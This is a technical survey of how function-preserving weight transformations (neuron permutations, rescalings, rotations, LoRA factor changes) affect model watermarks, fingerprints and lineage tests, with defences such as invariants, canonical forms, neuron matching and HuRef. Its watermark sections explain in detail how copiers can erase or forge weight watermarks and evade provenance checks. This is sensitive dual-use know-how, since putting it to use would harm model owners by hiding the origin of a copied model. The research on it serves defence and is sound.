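A LoRA adapter adds the product BA of two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), to a d × k weight matrix W. Any invertible r × r matrix G cancels in the product:

BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A),

so two adapter files can look unrelated and still make the same change to the model. An adapter with r = 16 has 256 free numbers of this kind for every matrix it changes. They disappear if the developer adds BA to W and publishes only the sum.

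If a change of basis turns a weight matrix W in the main model into QᵀW, its adapter BA must become (QᵀB)A. An adapter made for the original model will generally not work on a rotated copy until someone converts it.

### Rounding

These equalities hold in exact arithmetic, but language models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic. One common 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. Most rescaled or rotated weights do not fit the format exactly, so the computer rounds them. Scaling by a power of two requires no rounding as long as the result stays within the format's range.

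Permutations don't change the value of any stored number, but they can change the output slightly because the computer may add the same terms in a different order. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. Hardware often keeps running totals at higher precision, which makes such errors smaller.

An orthogonal matrix does not magnify rounding errors, but a matrix C that is close to having no inverse can magnify them greatly, because C or C⁻¹ then has very large entries. Very large scaling factors can also push a number outside the format's range.

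The measured differences are small. Fernandez and colleagues rewrote the weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and measured the distortion in its generated text. It was 0.20% for permutations of heads and neurons, 0.18% for rotations of query–key pairs, 0.24% for offsetting changes to gains and weights, and 1.77% for all three together. Kim rescaled the matrix pairs of a 124-million-parameter model and found that its loss on held-out text barely changed. Generated text can exaggerate a tiny difference because, when two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding error can decide which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ.

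### Allowed changes by part

Each change in the table below preserves the whole model's function in exact arithmetic, and the changes can be combined. The list may be incomplete, since Tran and colleagues know of no full account of the symmetries of deep models across layers.

| Part | Allowed transformation | What restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Gated feed-forward layer | Permute neurons; multiply a neuron's W_up column by any nonzero c and divide its W_down row by c | The gate cannot change scale |
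| Plain feed-forward layer | Permute neurons; with ReLU, also rescale by positive factors | GELU allows only permutation |
| Experts | Permute experts with their router weights; change each expert internally as a feed-forward layer | The router weights must move with the experts |
| Attention heads | Permute heads | Heads that share keys and values must stay in one group |
| Queries and keys | W_QC and W_KC⁻ᵀ for any invertible C | Rotary encoding leaves scaled rotations of coordinate pairs; grouped queries need one C per group; normalisation rules out most of the rest but frees the overall scale of each matrix |
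| Values and outputs | W_VD and D⁻¹W_O for any invertible D | Grouped queries need one D per group |
| Residual stream, order | Permute coordinates | One permutation for the whole model |
| Residual stream, basis | Any rotation Q | RMSNorm with its gains merged into the next matrices; LayerNorm needs conversion first; one Q for the whole model |
| Normalisation gains | Multiply g_j by any nonzero α_j and divide row j of the next matrices by α_j | Every matrix that reads the normalised vector must change |
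| Low-rank adapter | BG and G⁻¹A for any invertible G | Disappears once BA is merged into W |

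## Why a reading that depends on coordinates can fail

Any change that preserves a model's outputs may still move the number that a weight-level mechanism reads. Write R(θ) for that reading, which could be the strength of a watermark or a similarity to a suspected parent. Someone calibrates the mechanism first, by writing the watermark, recording the fingerprint or choosing a threshold, and takes the reading later. The general argument against relying on it has three premises:

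1. R varies along an orbit, so R(gθ) differs from R(θ) for some symmetry g.
2. Someone hostile controls the weights between calibration and reading.
3. Applying g is cheap and doesn't make the model worse.

If all three hold, the hostile party can replace θ with gθ, which changes the reading but not the function the model computes. In the two-neuron ReLU network, for example, a swap and a rescaling lowered the cosine similarity with the original file from 1 to −0.08. The argument also applies to resistance to harmful fine-tuning, with the course of the attacker's training run in place of R, because training steps generally depend on the scale of the weights as well as on the function they compute.

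### When the argument applies

Whether a reading changes depends on which symmetry is applied. The sum of a layer's squared weights, for example, stays the same under every permutation but changes under rescaling. For the reading to fail, the change must also be large enough to alter the verdict. If the reading depends on neuron order, a permutation usually changes it enough, because a random shuffle leaves on average only one neuron in its original place, however large the layer.

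The second premise is false when a provider checks its own training run, or when customers only send fine-tuning data. But a reading can fail even when nobody is trying to defeat it. For example, a company could accidentally ruin a coordinate-dependent fingerprint by compressing a model with QuaRot's rotations.

There is good evidence that function-preserving weight changes are easy to make. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that permutation requires no retraining, and *FNF* (2026) describes permutation and scaling as effective ways to hide a model from direct weight comparison. In an experiment in *SELF* (2025), a permutation substantially altered the query and key weights but changed the model's next-token scores by only 0.00008.

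Nobody can tell from a weight file alone that someone has permuted its neurons, because every order was equally likely to begin with. Other kinds of rewriting may make the file look abnormal.

Rescaling and rotation are easier to notice. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) describes a network with hand-built weights, some unusually large, that looked quite unlike trained networks until the researchers rescaled it. A rotated transformer may lack the few very large coordinates that trained models tend to have, and its normalisation gains may all equal 1. But a copier can choose modest scaling factors, and honest developers rotate models too. Odd-looking weights are therefore a reason to investigate, but they don't identify the parent model.

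An auditor who has the original model can often match the copy back to it, neuron by neuron, but this requires a candidate parent. Showing that a file descends from none of the models on a long list is much harder, and some of those models may be private.

### Invariants, canonical forms and matching

The most direct fix is to read a quantity that the symmetries do not change. In the two-neuron example, rescaling does not change the product of each neuron's input and output weights (6 and −4), and sorting the two products makes the reading invariant to permutation as well.

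An invariant may discard important information. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, consider reading a low-rank adapter BA through its singular values, which stay the same when BG and G⁻¹A replace B and A. The singular values also stay the same when −B replaces B, which reverses the adapter's effect and can wreck the model. Reading every entry of BA avoids this problem, but for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, the product has 256 times as many entries as the two factors combined.

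A second repair converts every model to a canonical form before comparing them. The 2017 paper's method rescales each network to minimise its sum of squared weights, then sorts the neurons in each layer by the size of their weights. For the two-neuron network, minimising the sum makes each neuron's input and output weights equal in size. The original list (2, −1, 3, 4) and the disguised list (−1, 20, 4, 0.3) both become approximately (−2, 2.45, 2, 2.45).

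When two neurons have nearly the same size, a little fine-tuning can reverse their order and give the fine-tuned model a quite different canonical form from the original's. Better rules can't always prevent such jumps. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) proves that if rotations and reflections act on d × n matrices with n greater than d, no canonical form changes continuously with the matrix.

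The simplest case, with d = 1 and n = 2, shows why no continuous rule for canonical forms can work. The only symmetry is a change of sign, so the canonical form of a vector v must be either v or −v. Suppose the canonical form of (1, 0) is (1, 0) itself. As v rotates gradually through 180 degrees from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), continuity requires its canonical form to remain equal to v, so the canonical form of (−1, 0) is (−1, 0). But (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are equivalent, so they should have the same canonical form.

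Canonical forms can still work well in practice. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) builds one for low-rank adapters. The method factors B and Aᵀ into matrices with perpendicular unit columns and small r × r remainders, then computes the singular values and directions of the remainders' product. This takes 0.8 milliseconds per adapter matrix, compared with 73 milliseconds for the direct calculation on the full product. When the adapters were transformed by random matrices G, a network reading the canonical form gave almost the same results, while one reading the raw factors degraded sharply. The canonical form is not completely unique, because the two directions in each pair can change sign together and equal singular values don't fix their directions.

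Neuron matching aligns one model directly with another, so it doesn't require putting all models in one agreed form. But the best pairing makes even unrelated models look more alike, so anyone who matches first has to recalibrate the threshold on unrelated models that have also been matched.

### Networks that read weights

The third repair is to build the symmetry into the model that reads the weights. Researchers have trained neural networks, often called metanetworks, to predict another network's properties, such as its accuracy or training data, from its weights. Putterman and colleagues suggest detecting harmful fine-tunes as one use.

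A metanetwork F is invariant if F(gθ) = F(θ). Designers usually stack equivariant layers, for which F(gθ) = gF(θ), and end with an invariant step. Putterman and colleagues' GL-net multiplies B on the left by a learned matrix Φ and A on the right by a learned matrix Ψ. A change of factors G acts between B and A, so it doesn't interfere with either multiplication. The last step forms the small product ΦBAΨ, typically 32 × 32, in which G cancels.

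The options for an n × m adapter matrix of rank r compare as follows. A reader is "expressive" if it can approximate any well-behaved target that is invariant to G.

| What the reader receives | Invariant to | Expressive | Preparation cost, in proportion to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | Nothing | Yes | (n + m)r |
| Factors rotated to match a template | Rotations only | Yes | (n + m)r² |
| Singular values | Every invertible G | No | (n + m)r² |
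| Full product BA | Every invertible G | Yes | nmr |
| Raw factors, read by GL-net | Every invertible G | Yes | (n + m)r |

In theory, GL-net loses nothing by handling the symmetry. Han and colleagues compared it with three ordinary networks that read raw factors, on the task of inferring facial attributes in the photos used to train image-model adapters. GL-net scored 49 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false labels, the ordinary networks scored between 6 and 16, and the canonical form scored 50. On adapters trained on emotional text, GL-net did no better than chance, and the canonical form did only somewhat better. These results suggest that the symmetry is clearly worth handling, but that doing so doesn't guarantee a useful reader.

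Equivariance restricts what each layer can compute. Tran, Guérand and colleagues argue in *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) that the usual condition is stricter than necessary. A layer that maps weights to weights can instead satisfy F(gθ) = g′F(θ) for some symmetry g′, because g′F(θ) still computes the same function as F(θ). This relaxation helps inside the reader, but they point out that the final prediction must be strictly invariant.

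Model size is also a limit. *Interfaces and Modules* groups coordinates that must move together, which reduces an 85-million-parameter transformer from about 84,000 neurons to 301 groups. Its reader could process GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor, but that test measured only memory and time. GPT-2 Medium is about a twentieth the size of the smallest Llama 2. The reader is also invariant only to permutations, so the invertible matrices that cancel inside attention heads could still change its predictions.

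Kiwitt, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2025) found in *Symmetries in Weight Space Learning* that whether a reader should remove all the symmetries it can depends on what it is supposed to predict. Removing the redundancy in low-rank adapters can leave a reader unable to represent some of the targets. This is consistent with the results of Han and colleagues, since a task such as predicting an adapter's accuracy depends only on the product BA. Ancestry is different because it is partly a question of how the adapter came to have its particular factors.

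### The limit of total invariance

A reading that is invariant to every function-preserving change would depend only on the function the weights compute. It would therefore be the same for a copied model and an independently trained one with identical outputs.

Since ReLU(z) = (|z| + z)/2, the two-neuron network's function 3·ReLU(2x) + 4·ReLU(−x) equals 5|x| + x. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* gives a complete test of equivalence for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The test amounts to adding up the absolute-value terms that bend in the same place, then comparing the totals and the linear remainder. Here the result is (5, 1), the coefficients of |x| and x. An independently trained network of this kind that computes 5|x| + x would also give (5, 1), whatever its width.

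Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, states that one can infer a property of the weights from the function only if every weight setting that computes that function has the property. His example is a stack of three attention layers with two input tokens, where the middle layer always makes the two token vectors identical. The last layer then averages two equal vectors, so its attention scores have no effect. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs therefore cannot tell even whether the matrix that produces those scores is zero.

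Models with different histories can compute the same function, so a lineage test needs to measure a property that the function doesn't determine. Internal activations are one possibility. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* shows that two networks with surplus neurons can compute exactly the same function while their internal patterns of similarity between inputs are nearly uncorrelated. Permuting neurons doesn't affect these patterns, so they could distinguish a copy from an independent model that computes the same function. But someone who copies a model could alter the patterns by duplicating neurons or adding idle ones.

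If any quantity differs between two networks with the same function, replacing one network's weights with the other's changes the quantity but not the function. A lineage test therefore has to be invariant to the function-preserving changes a copier can easily make and sensitive to others. It is only as safe as those other changes are hard to find or carry out.

Some internal comparisons do not help either. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves, under standard assumptions, that models with identical behaviour have final-layer activations related by an invertible linear map plus a constant shift. A test that treated final layers as the same if they differed only by such a transformation would therefore find a match between any two of these models.

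Exact twins are a limiting case, because independently trained large models don't agree on every output. Konda proves that, for almost all weights, the function of a plain stack of single-head softmax attention layers determines each layer's score matrix when written in the input's coordinates, so two such stacks with identical outputs must share those matrices. Recovering the matrices from outputs is difficult, however. Near a zero input, detecting the last layer's scores takes derivatives of order 3 with one layer, 7 with two, 19 with three and 55 with four. An invariant computed from the weights can use the matrices directly, so a reading can contain far more evidence of ancestry than a practical behavioural test, even when the function determines that reading in principle.

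### Invariance to a stated set of changes

Nobody can list all the symmetries of a large language model, and Zhu and colleagues say the same of any nontrivial deep model. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* gives a condition under which a network has no symmetries beyond those of its components, but someone has to prove that the condition holds. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* still called it an open problem whether the function of a deep, non-linear attention network determines its weights up to known symmetries. Konda's theorem settles the case of stacks with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers, normalisation layers or residual stream.

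Even a tiny model can have equivalent weights that its obvious symmetry does not connect. Tran, Guérand and colleagues take f(x) = abx, whose obvious symmetry multiplies a by c and divides b by c. When ab is nonzero, this symmetry connects every two weight pairs (a, b) that compute the same function. But (1, 0) and (0, 1) both compute the zero function, and no choice of c turns one into the other.

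So a claim of invariance must specify which transformations it covers, and that list can include too many or too few. *Interfaces and Modules* reports that an earlier weight-reading design treated some reorderings across attention heads as harmless although they change the function, and also left out some valid ones. If a reader misses a valid symmetry, that symmetry can be used to disguise a model from it, and if it ignores a change that alters the function, it may treat different models as the same.

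### Missed detections and false accusations

A copier who rewrites a model's weights wants to cause a missed detection, in which a descendant passes for an unrelated model. This takes little skill when the reading depends on neuron order, because almost any shuffle of the neurons is enough. Causing a false accusation, in which an unrelated model passes for a descendant, usually requires moving the reading to a particular value.

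An accuser can sometimes fake a match by altering their own file. If they first reorder the neurons of the supposed parent to fit the other model, the pairing in the exact test of Zhu and colleagues will look perfect even if the models are unrelated. The test's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the reordered parent is no longer independent of the other model. A copy of the parent dated before the other model's release would rule out the trick. So would Zhu and colleagues' second test, which matches neurons in two separate ways and checks whether the pairings agree. Reordering changes both pairings in the same way, so it can't affect whether they agree.

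Similar training could also lead to false accusations, even when nobody is trying to deceive the auditor. To check, Zhu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different data order. Their second test gave p-values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. The last would count as a match at the common 5% threshold, though one such value in four is not very surprising. Related models gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷, so an auditor can set a far stricter threshold and still detect them.

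## Watermarks written into weights

To read a watermark from a weight file, the owner needs a rule that turns stored numbers into a message. In most published schemes, the rule depends on the positions, magnitudes or signs of certain numbers. Function-preserving transformations can change all three.

### A message in the signs of sums

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, proposed what they believed was the first watermark for a neural network. They worked on image classifiers with convolutional layers, whose neurons are filters. Each filter slides small grids of weights across the image, one for each input channel, which is the output of one filter in the previous layer.

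The owner picks a layer and a message b of T bits, and draws a secret matrix X of random numbers with T rows. The owner then averages the layer's weights over all its filters, which leaves one number for each grid position and input channel, and writes these numbers as a list w. With 3 × 3 grids and 64 input channels, w has 576 entries. Each bit of the message is the sign of a weighted sum of the entries:

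b_j = 1 if Σᵢ X_ji w_i ≥ 0, and b_j = 0 otherwise.

An ordinary network gives random bits. To get the right ones, the owner trains the network to minimise

E = E₀ + λE_R,

where E₀ is the usual training loss and λ sets the strength of a penalty,

E_R = −Σⱼ [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)], with y_j = sigmoid(Σᵢ X_ji w_i).

The penalty is large when a sum has the wrong sign, and it approaches zero as the sum moves further to the correct side. Training changes w but leaves X fixed.

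Embedding a 256-bit message during training did not harm the classifier, whose test error was 7.97% with the mark and 8.04% without it. When Uchida and colleagues instead edited the finished weights directly, the error had risen to 10.57% by the time every bit could be read correctly. The trained-in message survived fine-tuning with no wrong bits. It also survived the removal of 65% of the layer's weights, and removing 80% made only two bits wrong. Writing a second message into the same layer with the same method could do more damage. It corrupted 30.9% of the first message's bits in the smallest layer tested, but only 0.4% in the largest.

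### What reordering does to the message

Uchida's team knew that the order of a layer's filters is arbitrary, so they averaged over the filters to remove its effect. (*Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (2020) gives the same reason for averaging.) But the average still depends on the order of the previous layer's filters. If someone reorders those, this layer's input channels must be reordered to match to preserve the network's function, which also reorders the entries of w.

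Suppose w = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and X has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The sums are 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the message is 1, 0. Permuting w to (−0.2, 0.1, 0.5) changes the sums to −0.1 and 0.6, so the owner reads 0, 1. Rescaling can also corrupt the message. Dividing the second channel's activation by 4 and multiplying its weight by 4 gives w = (0.5, −0.8, 0.1), with sums of −0.3 and −0.7, so the owner reads 0, 0.

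Both bits flipped in the first case, but in a long message a random permutation flips about half of them. That is the worst result for the owner, because an unrelated model would also get about half the bits wrong. (If every bit were wrong, the owner could simply invert the message.)

### Nine schemes and three transformations

Yan, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *And Then There Were None*, tested function-preserving weight changes on nine watermarking schemes from 2017 to 2022. They watermarked a model with each scheme, using its designers' settings, then shuffled the model's neurons, rescaled them by positive factors and flipped their signs.

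Sign flips do not normally preserve a ReLU network's function, but most of these models used batch normalisation, which makes such flips possible. Batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each neuron's weighted sum, divides by a stored spread, multiplies by a learned gain and adds an offset. Changing the signs of the neuron's weights, bias and stored mean reverses the sign of the normalised value, and changing the sign of the gain reverses it back before the result reaches the ReLU.

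The owner could read all nine messages perfectly before the changes. The table gives the percentage of wrong bits afterwards.

| Scheme | What the owner reads | Rescaling | Shuffling | Sign flips | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Signs of random sums of averaged weights | 47 | 54 | 66 | 51 |
| RIGA | Output of a small network that reads the weights | 44 | 34 | 52 | 50 |
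| IPR-GAN | Signs of normalisation gains | 0 | 47 | 50 | 52 |
| Greedy Residuals | Signs of averages of the largest pooled weights | 3 | 48 | 52 | 52 |
| Lottery Verification | Positions of the weights that pruning removed | 0 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| DeepSigns | Signs of random sums of average activations | 48 | 52 | 59 | 51 |
| IPR-IC | Signs of a captioning model's hidden state | 0 | 48 | 50 | 51 |
| DeepIPR | Signs of gains computed from weights and a secret input | 48 | 50 | 50 | 52 |
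| Passport-aware normalisation | Signs of similar gains, after a further small network | 22 | 51 | 45 | 52 |

The models' scores did not change. Each scheme failed under the transformations that change what it reads. Positive rescaling can't affect a scheme that reads only signs, and neither rescaling nor sign flips affect a record of which weights are missing. But all nine schemes depended on neuron order, so shuffling the neurons alone ruined most of the messages. Reading activations instead of weights did not help, because a neuron's activation moves with the neuron.

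DeepIPR and passport-aware normalisation offer a second proof of ownership. The owner keeps a private normalisation layer, the "passport", and shows that the model still works with this layer swapped in. After the three transformations, the DeepIPR model's accuracy with its passport fell from 67.89% to 0.30%, while its accuracy without it stayed at 67.94%.

The attacker did not need training data or knowledge of the scheme, and did not have to change every neuron. For the 2017 scheme, rescaling fewer than 10% of the neurons was enough. Yan and colleagues also correct other researchers' earlier claim that this scheme is immune to permutation. The averaging protects it only if the attacker doesn't shuffle the previous layer, and an attacker who doesn't know which layer holds the mark will shuffle them all.

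The same symmetries let an attacker forge a watermark as well as erase one. If the signs of the gains encode the watermark, an attacker can flip them to replace the owner's signature with their own, with almost no effort. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) later introduced a weight-based scheme designed specifically to resist forging and overwriting.

The owner in these tests applied each reading procedure as published and did not try to undo the changes, so the error rates don't mean that the message was gone from the weights. As a remedy, Yan's team suggested sorting the chosen weights before writing the message, so that the owner could sort them again before reading it. RIGA already sorted weights, but only in the part of the method that hides the mark from detectors.

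### Idle neurons

Uchida's team worried in 2017 about methods that enlarge a trained network without changing its function. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested such a method on the same nine schemes by adding idle neurons to each layer.

Eight of the nine reading procedures could not run because they expected matrices of a fixed size. To get a reading, the researchers deleted the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer was the expected size. Even then, adding fewer than 5% more neurons was enough in most cases to raise the error too high for the owner to claim a match. Lottery Verification worked once its reader could handle the larger layer, so part of the problem was fragile software.

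Idle neurons with zero weights are easy to find, so Yan and colleagues also tested groups of neurons with ordinary-looking weights. In some groups, the neurons' contributions to the next layer cancelled out. Other groups were made of split copies of an original neuron.

A defender who knows the method can find neurons whose input weights are proportional to each other, merge them, and delete any that then contribute nothing. This removed the idle neurons but did not recover any of the nine messages, because merging doesn't reveal each neuron's original scale. A defender who also has the original marked model can recover the order and scale by comparing the two models, which makes the watermark readable again.

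### Restoring the order of the neurons

*Find the Lady* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for restoring neuron order by comparing a suspected copy with the original model. For each neuron in the original, the method computes the cosine similarity between that neuron's input weights and those of every neuron in the same layer of the copy. It treats the most similar neuron as the counterpart and moves it to the original position. It then reorders the next layer's inputs to match and repeats the process there.

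They had tried methods that needed less comparison. Ranking neurons by the size of their weights, as some canonical forms do, failed because some sizes differed by only about 0.00001. Identifying neurons by their responses to a specially designed input put only 10% of them in the right place after 1% more training. Using one designed input per neuron worked, but storing all the inputs took more memory than storing the model.

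The cosine method did much better. The researchers shuffled the second-to-last layer of nine kinds of network, mostly for image and video tasks, and then damaged the networks in various ways. When the damage was fine-tuning for up to 10% of the original training time, the method returned every neuron to its original position in all nine. It also restored the 2017 watermark after a shuffle.

Some of its failures hardly matter, because the model had stopped working too. With weights rounded to 2 bits, the method placed only 10% of the neurons correctly in ResNet-101, an image classifier, but by then the classifier was wrong 99.9% of the time. Other failures are more serious:

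- When the researchers deleted 99% of the weights in ResNet-101's shuffled layer, the method misplaced about a fifth of the neurons, while the classifier's error rose only from 22.6% to 26.0%.
- With 91% of the layer's weights deleted in YOLO, an object detector, it misplaced a third of the neurons, and the detector's error barely moved, from 48.7% to 50%.
- Under heavy random noise, it placed only 41% of the neurons correctly in DeepLab, which labels the regions of an image, and DeepLab's error rose from 32% to 38%.

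So an attacker can sometimes defeat the repair and keep a usable model. ResNet and YOLO can work without most of the damaged layer because they have connections that carry information past it. These tests also shuffled only one layer. If an attacker shuffles every layer, a repair mistake in one layer scrambles the inputs that the method compares in the next.

Cosine similarity ignores positive rescaling, which helps find a rescaled neuron but means that a perfect match can hide a change of scale. De Sousa Trias and colleagues show an example in which such a change, with nothing to offset it, made a model miss a pedestrian. They recommend comparing the sizes of the weights as well. Their rule, as stated, would have trouble with sign flips, because the rule selects the highest similarity and a flipped neuron has a similarity of −1 with its original. Selecting the largest absolute value would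 fix this.

The repair requires the original model, which an owner normally has. But an owner who can match thousands of neurons between two files already has strong evidence that one came from the other. The watermark is then useful mainly for what the owner can't learn from matching, such as which customer received the copy.

### The symmetry as the message

Fernandez and colleagues use function-preserving symmetries to carry the watermark. The developer transforms the model's weights differently for each customer without changing what the model computes, so the choice of transformation identifies the customer.

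For each layer, the developer picks 2^k transformations at random from the very large set available and numbers them. Applying one of them to the layer encodes k bits. With k = 2, for example, four secret orderings of a layer's neurons stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11. A model with 32 layers, two permutations per layer and k = 4 carries 32 × 2 × 4 = 256 bits, enough to distinguish about 10^77 copies.

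To read the watermark in a leaked copy, the developer applies all 2^k candidates to the original matrix and picks the result closest to the leaked matrix by squared difference. The match need not be exact, so this can still work if the copy has changed somewhat since the customer received it. The developer then compares the full message with the list of customers, allowing for a few errors.

The experiments used k = 8, so each choice wrote one byte, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA carried 64 bytes in its permutations. Every byte was still correct after fine-tuning (tested on only one marked model) and after the removal of half the weights. After the weights were rounded to 3 bits, 72% of the bytes were readable from 100 rows of each matrix, and all of them were readable from the full matrices, which took about 20 minutes. Even 72% is more than enough to detect the watermark, because 8 correct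 bytes out of 64 would occur by chance only about once in 100 million readings.

Marking also takes little compute. Writing the permutations into the 7-billion-parameter model took 3.5 seconds, and a 70-billion-parameter model took 37 seconds, both without a graphics processor. Earlier methods had to train the mark into the model, and according to Fernandez's team, the largest model marked this way had about 300 million parameters.

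Fernandez et al. acknowledge that a malicious customer who knows the method can overwrite the watermark by applying new transformations, without degrading the model. Combining permutations, rescalings and query–key rotations helps against someone who overlooks one of them, but not against someone who redoes all three. After such an attack, the developer could still show that the file is an unauthorised copy but could not identify who leaked it.

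Uchida's team uses training to write its watermark into the values of the weights, so the owner can still read it after a shuffle by restoring the neuron order. This is one advantage over a message stored only in the neuron order, which a shuffle erases.

### Error-correcting permutations

*Robust and Efficient Watermarking of Large Language Models Using Error Correction Codes* (Luan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses Reed–Solomon codes to try to make permutation marks harder to remove. These codes add redundant symbols to a message so that a reader can repair damage. The developer turns a customer's identifier of k symbols into a codeword of n symbols, then converts each codeword symbol into a permutation. Each permutation goes into one slot of the model, such as the neurons of a feed-forward layer or the heads of an attention layer. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters has at most 33 slots.

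The developer later recovers the permutations by neuron matching, which is faster than trying every candidate. Luan's team designed this step to work even if the user has also rescaled weights or transformed the queries and keys. The code then recovers the identifier as long as

2E + S ≤ n − k,

where E is the number of wrong symbols in unknown positions and S is the number of damaged symbols in known positions. Suppose the identifier has 3 symbols and the codeword fills all 33 slots, so that n − k = 30. The developer can then repair 15 errors in unknown positions or 30 in known ones. A random shuffle will usually count as damage in a known position, because only a tiny share of all possible orderings stands for any symbol, so a shuffled slot is easy to recognise.

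This protects against partial tampering. Someone who shuffles the feed-forward neurons but not the attention heads would damage 16 of the 33 slots in this example, and the developer could still identify the customer.

Luan and colleagues report that their watermark strongly resisted removal in tests on six language models, against adversaries who may know the scheme but not the developer's secrets. Such an adversary has no reason to stop at 16 or even 30 of the 33 slots, because shuffling them all takes hardly more effort and does more damage than the error-correcting code can repair.

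A better code can't recover the message if the user has applied a uniformly random permutation to every slot. Each final ordering of a slot is then equally likely, whatever ordering it had before, so the slot contains no information about the symbol that the developer put there. With three neurons, for instance, randomly shuffling either ABC or CAB gives each of the six orderings with a probability of one in six. Redundancy doesn't help because it only spreads the message over more slots, which the user has also randomised.

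Even if a leaker knows how the scheme works, the developer will almost always notice the tampering, because random permutations rarely form a valid codeword. The leaker also can't easily frame another customer, because that would take a valid codeword for that customer, which requires the developer's secrets or the customer's copy. But the leaker can still stay anonymous by making the message unreadable.

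### Messages in invariant quantities

A developer can also put the message into quantities that the symmetries do not change. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) does this without retraining. The method gives each user a unique key and computes a watermark value by solving linear constraints built from the model's invariants. It also adds noise so that users can't easily locate the mark by comparing their copies. In tests on Llama 3, Phi-3 and Gemma, the mark was strongly robust to permutation, fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation.

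To write a message into quantities that are invariant to permutation, the developer has to change at least one of them, so the marked model is no longer a permuted copy of the original. A permutation mark guarantees that every customer's copy computes exactly the same function. Without that guarantee, the developer has to check that the mark does not make the model worse.

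## Fingerprints from invariant combinations of weights

The simplest way to fingerprint a model is to treat all its weights as one long list of numbers. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) computed the cosine similarity between LLaMA-7B and ten models that other groups built from it, some by training it further on Chinese text or teaching it to read images. Every similarity was above 99.5%. LLaMA-7B's similarity to four independently trained models of the same size was between 0.3% and 1.5%.

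The gap is so wide because two unrelated vectors of 7 billion numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular, while fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly. Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with an added penalty on its similarity to the original. As the similarity fell, the model's average score on eight benchmarks quickly dropped to the level of random guessing.

But the weights can also be changed without training. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) permuted the feed-forward neurons of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which lowered its cosine similarity to the original weights to 0.39. Nearly two-thirds of the model's weights are in the feed-forward layers. The rest stayed in place, which explains most of the remaining similarity. Permuting the residual stream as well would have moved almost all of the model's weights.

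Very long training can also weaken the raw comparison. In the same tests, Llemma's similarity to its parent, Llama 2, was only 0.51. *SELF* cites an earlier measurement of 0.01 for the same pair, so the result probably also depends on how one lines up the two files.

### HuRef's three terms

HuRef replaces the raw weights with products in which certain function-preserving changes cancel. Zeng and colleagues consider three kinds of change: invertible matrices C and D inserted into attention, a permutation R of the feed-forward neurons, and a permutation P of the residual stream. Let X hold the embeddings of some chosen tokens, one per row, and let W₁ and W₂ be the two matrices of a plain feed-forward layer. Together, the changes have this effect:

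- X → XP
- W_Q → PᵀW_QC and W_K → PᵀW_KC⁻ᵀ
- W_V → PᵀW_VD and W_O → D⁻¹W_OP
- W₁ → PᵀW₁R and W₂ → RᵀW₂P

Multiplying the new query matrix by the transpose of the new key matrix gives

PᵀW_QC · C⁻¹W_KᵀP = PᵀW_QW_KᵀP.

The inserted matrix C has gone, but P is still there at both ends. (The transposes matter here. If W_K became W_KC⁻¹ instead, the middle of the product would be CC⁻ᵀ, which cancels only when C is symmetric.) Multiplying by the embeddings on both sides removes P as well:

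XP · PᵀW_QW_KᵀP · PᵀXᵀ = XW_QW_KᵀXᵀ.

The same steps work for the other two pairs of matrices, so a layer has three terms that are invariant to all these changes:

- M_a = XW_QW_KᵀXᵀ
- M_b = XW_VW_OXᵀ
- M_f = XW₁W₂Xᵀ

Each entry of M_a is proportional to the sum, over all heads, of the attention scores that the layer would give two tokens if it received their embeddings directly, without normalisation or position encoding. Because the scores are summed, the order of the heads doesn't matter either. Rescaling a neuron also leaves M_f unchanged, because the factor on its input weights cancels the inverse factor on its output weights.

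To choose the tokens, an auditor splits a large standard collection of text into tokens, discards vocabulary tokens that never occur in it, and keeps the rarest of the rest. Further training changes the embeddings of rare tokens least, and discarding the unused ones removes most tokens that a later developer added to the vocabulary. HuRef then computes the three terms for each of the last two layers, which gives six square tables whose size doesn't depend on the model's.

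The invariant terms of the ten LLaMA-7B descendants had a similarity of between 91% and 99.95% with the parent's, compared with 3.2% or less for the four independent models. In a larger test with 51 descendants of 18 base models, every descendant was most similar to the base model it came from.

A company can use HuRef without releasing its weights. The invariant terms could leak information about the model, so a small neural network converts them into the input of an image generator, which produces a picture of a dog. Related models should get similar pictures, and people who compared the pictures judged correctly 94.7% of the time. The company also publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the picture came from the weights it has committed to without revealing anything else about those weights.

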